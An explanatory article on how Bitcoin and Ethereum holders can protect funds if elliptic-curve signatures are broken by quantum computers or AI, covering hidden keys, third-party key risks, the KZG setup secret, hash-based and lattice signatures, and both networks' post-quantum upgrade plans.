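In April, Babbush and colleagues, including Drake, had already given much the same advice. They wrote that if slow quantum computers came first, the first remedy would be to stop reusing public keys and expose as few of them as possible, not necessarily to adopt new signatures. In October Drake applied that remedy to a slow break by AI.

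### Avoiding the public queue

A Bitcoin owner facing a fast attack could offer a high fee to get the payment into the next block, but a thief can outbid almost anyone because the fee comes out of the stolen coins. In the worst case, the owner would have to give miners nearly the whole payment to keep it from the thief.

Keeping the transaction out of the public queue may be safer. Some Bitcoin miners accept transactions directly for a fee, so other people see the key only when the block appears. Ethereum has similar services, such as BuilderNet, which passes transactions to the firms that assemble blocks and runs on hardware meant to keep the transactions private.

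Babbush and colleagues recommend private submission to reduce the risk, but it does not remove it. The owner has to trust the miner, who can read the key. Two miners also sometimes each find a block at about the same time, and the network discards one of the blocks. If the discarded block contained the owner's payment, the key is public and the coins are back at the old address. A thief could cause this by paying miners to abandon a block that reveals the key of an address with a very large balance.

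None of this is necessary if an attack takes a week, but if it takes minutes, an owner with a large balance would be wise to put off any payment that isn't urgent.

### Other people's keys

A hidden key protects a holder's coins from a forged signature by that holder. Many assets, however, also depend on signatures by other people.

Suppose Ben keeps 100,000 dollar-linked tokens in his new account. The issuer's administrators use ordinary Ethereum keys to authorise the creation of more tokens. A thief who computed those keys could create a billion tokens and sell them. Ben would still have his 100,000, but they might trade at ten cents each. The issuer would still have its dollars in the bank, so it might eventually pay genuine holders in full, after a long dispute over which holders are genuine.

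Babbush and colleagues estimate that about $200 billion in stablecoins and other tokenised assets depends on such keys. An administrator's account often holds almost no ether, so it would not appear on a list of rich targets. But a thief with its keys may be able to take over a contract or feed a lending service false prices that force borrowers to sell.

Bridges are another weak point. A bridge locks coins on one blockchain and issues substitutes on another, such as "wrapped" bitcoins for use on Ethereum. If a thief takes the locked coins, the substitutes lose their backing, even if the holder's public key is still hidden.

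| Held behind a hidden key | Whose keys still matter | What a thief with those keys could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Other holders' | Steal their coins and depress the price |
| Ether on the main network | Validators' | Disrupt the network |
| A dollar-linked token | The issuer's | Create unbacked tokens |
| Wrapped bitcoin | The bridge operators' | Take the real bitcoins |
| Funds on a layer-2 network | Its administrators' | Replace the code or take the deposits |
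| A deposit at a lending service | Its administrators' and price suppliers' | Set false prices or change the rules |

Customers of an exchange depend entirely on its keys. Babbush and colleagues worry in particular about hot wallets, the online accounts that exchanges use for automatic withdrawals. A hot wallet may hold little at any one time, but a theft from it could cause panic among customers whose coins are in cold storage.

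#### Validators

The damage from stolen validator keys depends on how much of the stake the thief controls. With less than a third, the thief can make those validators break the rules, which costs their owners part of their deposits and gets them ejected. More than a third lets the thief stop the network from finalising blocks, more than half lets them rewrite recent history, and more than two-thirds lets them finalise conflicting versions of the ledger.

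The large number of validators is a good defence. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a thief with 20 fast quantum computers would need more than nine months to control two-thirds of them. At Drake's pace of a week per key, one GPU cluster would need about 5,200 years to break the keys of a third of the 814,177 validators that Jin and colleagues counted in November. This assumes that stake is spread evenly, but Babbush and colleagues reported that a single pool, Lido, held about a fifth of it, so a thief might look for the few keys that govern a large pool. Validators also use a different curve from ordinary accounts, so breaking one would not necessarily break the other.

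#### The KZG secret

Large numbers do not protect the system Ethereum uses to check data from layer-2 networks. These networks, such as Base and Arbitrum, publish their transaction data on Ethereum in large packets called blobs. Validators download small random samples of each blob, and a short proof shows that a sample belongs to it. The proof method is called KZG, after the cryptographers Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg.

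KZG relies on public points on a curve. The participants in a one-time ceremony computed them from a secret number and then destroyed the number. Anyone who recovered the number could forge proofs and convince validators that a blob was available even though nobody could reconstruct it. Babbush and colleagues call this an on-setup attack. Recovering the number takes one hard computation. After that, the attacker, or anyone who buys the number, can forge proofs on an ordinary computer until Ethereum replaces the points.

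A slow break would be enough here, because the points are permanently public and the thief needs to succeed only once. The thief could then stall layer-2 networks and demand a ransom. Babbush and colleagues estimate that bridges and layer-2 networks secure assets worth roughly 15 million ether. Many layer-2 networks still have administrators who can pause them in an emergency. This would limit the damage, but the administrators' keys are also targets.

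Bitcoin has no equivalent of the KZG secret. Its miners compete by computing hashes, so a broken curve would not let anyone take over mining. Bunker mode therefore covers more of the risk for people who hold plain bitcoins than for people with tokens and loans on Ethereum. Ethereum holders can reduce this extra risk by keeping long-term savings in ether on the main network.

### Is moving coins enough, and is it worth it?

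Eli Ben-Sasson of StarkWare objected to Drake's plan, saying that moving coins is not enough. For Ethereum he is clearly right, since no holder can hide an issuer's or a validator's key. He also has a commercial interest in a more thorough fix, because StarkWare's network, Starknet, already uses proofs built from hashes. But Drake offered bunker mode as a stopgap, and it can still be worth a few cents in fees even though its protection is incomplete.

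Taylor Monahan, a security researcher who founded the wallet company MyCrypto, made a more damaging objection. She argued that if someone broke the signatures in general, the coins would lose their value anyway, so hiding a key would only protect something worthless.

This would be true if the break were sudden, cheap and complete. If anyone could empty any exposed address within minutes, exchanges would stop trading, and few people would want to buy a coin they could not safely spend. Bitcoin has already lost 23% in two days without any known theft.

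A slow or expensive break would limit the number of thefts. A cluster that needed a week to break each key could rob about 52 addresses a year. The price would fall, perhaps very far, but developers would have time to change the rules, and people with hidden keys would still own their coins when trading recovered. Ethereum's community has made an emergency change before, in July 2016, when it altered the ledger to reverse a large theft from an investment fund called The DAO. It rejected a similar rescue in 2018.

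Monahan's point can go into the earlier calculation of whether to move. Let w be the share of their value that the coins would keep after a break. Moving is then worthwhile when

p × w × V > r × V + f,

where p is the chance of theft, V the value at the address, r the chance of losing the coins in the move, and f the fee. If w is zero, as Monahan expects, moving is never worthwhile. If the coins keep a fifth of their value, the chance of theft has to be five times as high as before to justify a move. For the person with half a bitcoin, the threshold rises from one in 800 to one in 160. For the exchange with 5,000 bitcoins, it rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000, which is still a very small chance.

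Her objection therefore gives small holders another reason to wait but hardly changes the case for exchanges. It also doesn't apply to a holder who has a fresh address ready and never needs it.

### Signatures that could replace ECDSA

Drake wants holders to stay in bunker mode until they can move to "post-AI cryptography", which has to be more than "post-quantum". Post-quantum schemes should withstand quantum computers, but they might still have a mathematical weakness that an AI model could find. The two main candidates differ a lot in how exposed they are to this risk.

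#### Signing with hashes

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised the simplest hash-based signature in the 1970s. Suppose Anna will later announce either "yes" or "no". She picks two random secrets, one for each answer, and publishes the hash of each. To sign "yes", she reveals the first secret, which anyone can hash and compare with what she published. To forge a "no", someone would have to reverse the other hash.

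To sign a transaction, she first reduces it to a 256-bit hash and treats each bit as a yes-or-no answer, which requires 256 pairs of secrets. Each secret and each hash is 32 bytes, so the 512 published hashes take up 16,384 bytes. The 256 secrets in the signature take up 8,192 bytes, compared with about 72 bytes for an ECDSA signature on Bitcoin.

Each of these keys can safely sign only once. A second signature would reveal the other secret in many of the pairs, and a forger could combine secrets from both signatures to sign a new message. Modern schemes such as SPHINCS+ solve this by combining a huge number of limited-use keys into a tree, with a single hash at the top as the public key.

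These signatures rely only on the hash function. They are bulky, but they contain none of the algebra that worries Drake.

#### Signing with lattices

In a typical lattice scheme, the owner picks a list of small secret numbers, s, and publishes a table of random numbers, A, along with

t = A × s + e (mod q),

where e is a list of small random errors and q is a fixed number. Without the errors, anyone could find s with school algebra. With them, no published method can do it in a realistic time once the lists are long enough. The leading US standard for such signatures, ML-DSA, has signatures of 2,420 bytes at its lowest security level. It uses structured lattices, in which the table A has a regular pattern.

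Vitalik Buterin has warned about relying on lattices, and results Anthropic published on 30 November give that warning some support. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the company used unreleased Claude models to find its attack on structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, explains that the attack would take vastly more computation against the current US standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

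The attack also needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and its other results strengthen the case for *unstructured* lattices, whose tables have no pattern. Buterin's caution is therefore reasonable, but the result does not show that lattices would fail against the kind of GPU-based break Drake described in October.

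CIRG expects the attack to improve but still wants organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break today's schemes far more easily. It also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics. An address that required both an ECDSA signature and a lattice signature would be safe as long as either scheme remained unbroken.

### Ethereum's plan

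In late November the Ethereum Foundation made defence against quantum computers and AI its highest priority and doubled its protocol security team, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Ethereum's developers plan to replace elliptic curves with hash-based methods in ordinary accounts, in validators' signatures, and in the blobs that now depend on KZG. If this works, it will fix most of the weaknesses that no holder can fix alone.

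Two days later, Foundation researchers recommended Keccak-256 as the single hash function for all of this (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). Keccak-256 already turns public keys into Ethereum addresses. *Ethereum Foundation backs Keccak for post-quantum work* (Cryptured, 2026) points out that the recommendation is a design choice, not a finished upgrade.

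The choice suits people in bunker mode because they already trust Keccak-256 to hide their public keys and could leave without trusting any new mathematics. But a flaw in this one function would damage everything at once, whereas a hybrid would spread the risk.

The main technical obstacle is size, because hash-based signatures are much harder to merge than the BLS signatures validators use now. The Foundation plans to have a program check the signatures and produce one short proof that all are valid. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reports that developers have built a proof system called WHIR into that program, leanVM, and that research will continue beyond 2027.

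The target date has moved earlier. Drake's original goal was 2029. *Ethereum apunta a diciembre de 2028 para su salto postcuántico* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that in November he was aiming to finish in December 2028. By early December, EconoTimes was giving mid-2028 for the AI-resistant upgrades, though the dates may not cover exactly the same work. Maldonado also notes that wallets must be moved separately. Even after the network accepts new signatures, each owner will have to switch, and exchanges will have to do it for millions of customers.

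Some other blockchains hope to move much faster. *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026) reports that Zcash's developers want to introduce quantum-resistant signatures this month, BNB Chain plans to start testing in January, and Solana aims to secure its assets by March 2027. Solana needs to move fastest because its addresses are public keys, so holders can't protect their funds by keeping those keys hidden.

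### Bitcoin's proposals

Bitcoin has no comparable schedule. Its best-known proposal, *BIP 360*, was still a draft in April. It would add an output type, Pay-to-Merkle-Root, that hides the key by removing Taproot's option of spending directly with it.

The older bc1q addresses already hide the public key when they receive funds, and the proposal would not change the signatures. Someone who moved funds from a fresh bc1q address to one of the new bc1z addresses would still reveal a vulnerable key with the first payment from the new address. The proposal matters because developers could later add post-quantum signatures to the same output type, and only that addition would let holders leave bunker mode.

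Developers have not agreed on which signature scheme to add. Bitcoin Optech describes a hash-based design called SHRIMPS, by the cryptographer Jonas Nick, which combines two SPHINCS+ keys into one. The first key can safely make only a few signatures, each under 2.5 kilobytes. If the owner needs more, the device switches to the second key, whose signatures take about 7.5 kilobytes. A person in bunker mode signs only once per address, so they would always get the smaller signatures.

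Even so, 2.5 kilobytes is about 35 times the size of an ECDSA signature. Bitcoin charges signature data at a quarter of the normal rate, so under today's rules a simple transfer would grow from about 110 virtual bytes to roughly 720. At the lowest fee rate and the 5 December price, the fee would rise from about 5 cents to about 31 cents, which savers can easily afford. But a block would hold only about a sixth as many such transfers.

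The developer known as Conduition is investigating a more compact alternative based on isogenies, which are mappings between elliptic curves. According to Bitcoin Optech, its keys and signatures are only about twice the size of today's, and wallets could still derive many addresses from one extended public key. But it would be a poor fit for anyone who shares Drake's distrust of algebra. In 2022 two researchers broke a different isogeny scheme, SIKE, on an ordinary computer.

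Agreeing on a change may be harder than working out the mathematics. Bitcoin has no equivalent of the Ethereum Foundation to coordinate one, and a dispute over block size in 2017 ended with some users leaving to form Bitcoin Cash. Much larger signatures could easily reopen that dispute.

### Waiting, and then leaving

Until post-quantum signatures arrive, holders mainly need to leave their savings untouched and pay everyday bills from a separate balance. Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum can yet check these signatures as a built-in part of an ordinary payment, so anyone offering to make existing coins "quantum-safe" today is offering something the network doesn't support.

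The most important news to watch for is the speed of an attack. A credible report of a break that takes weeks would be a reason to move funds out of exposed addresses at once, but payments from hidden ones could continue with care. If the break takes only minutes, that would be a reason to stop making Bitcoin payments from the savings, or to send them only through a trusted miner.

To leave, an owner signs one last ordinary transaction, which reveals the old public key while the coins move to a post-quantum address. If attacks are still slow by then, this is as safe as any other sweep. An owner with a modest balance could let others test the new wallets for a few months first, since new software has bugs. A large custodian has more reason to move early, before attacks get faster.

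If attacks are already fast, holders may need help from the network. Babbush and colleagues mention commit-reveal schemes, in which the owner first records a hash of the planned payment and reveals the public key only after that record is safely on the ledger. A thief who then computes the private key has no earlier record to match. The network would have to reject payments without a matching record, and the scheme could help only owners whose public keys were still hidden when they made the record.
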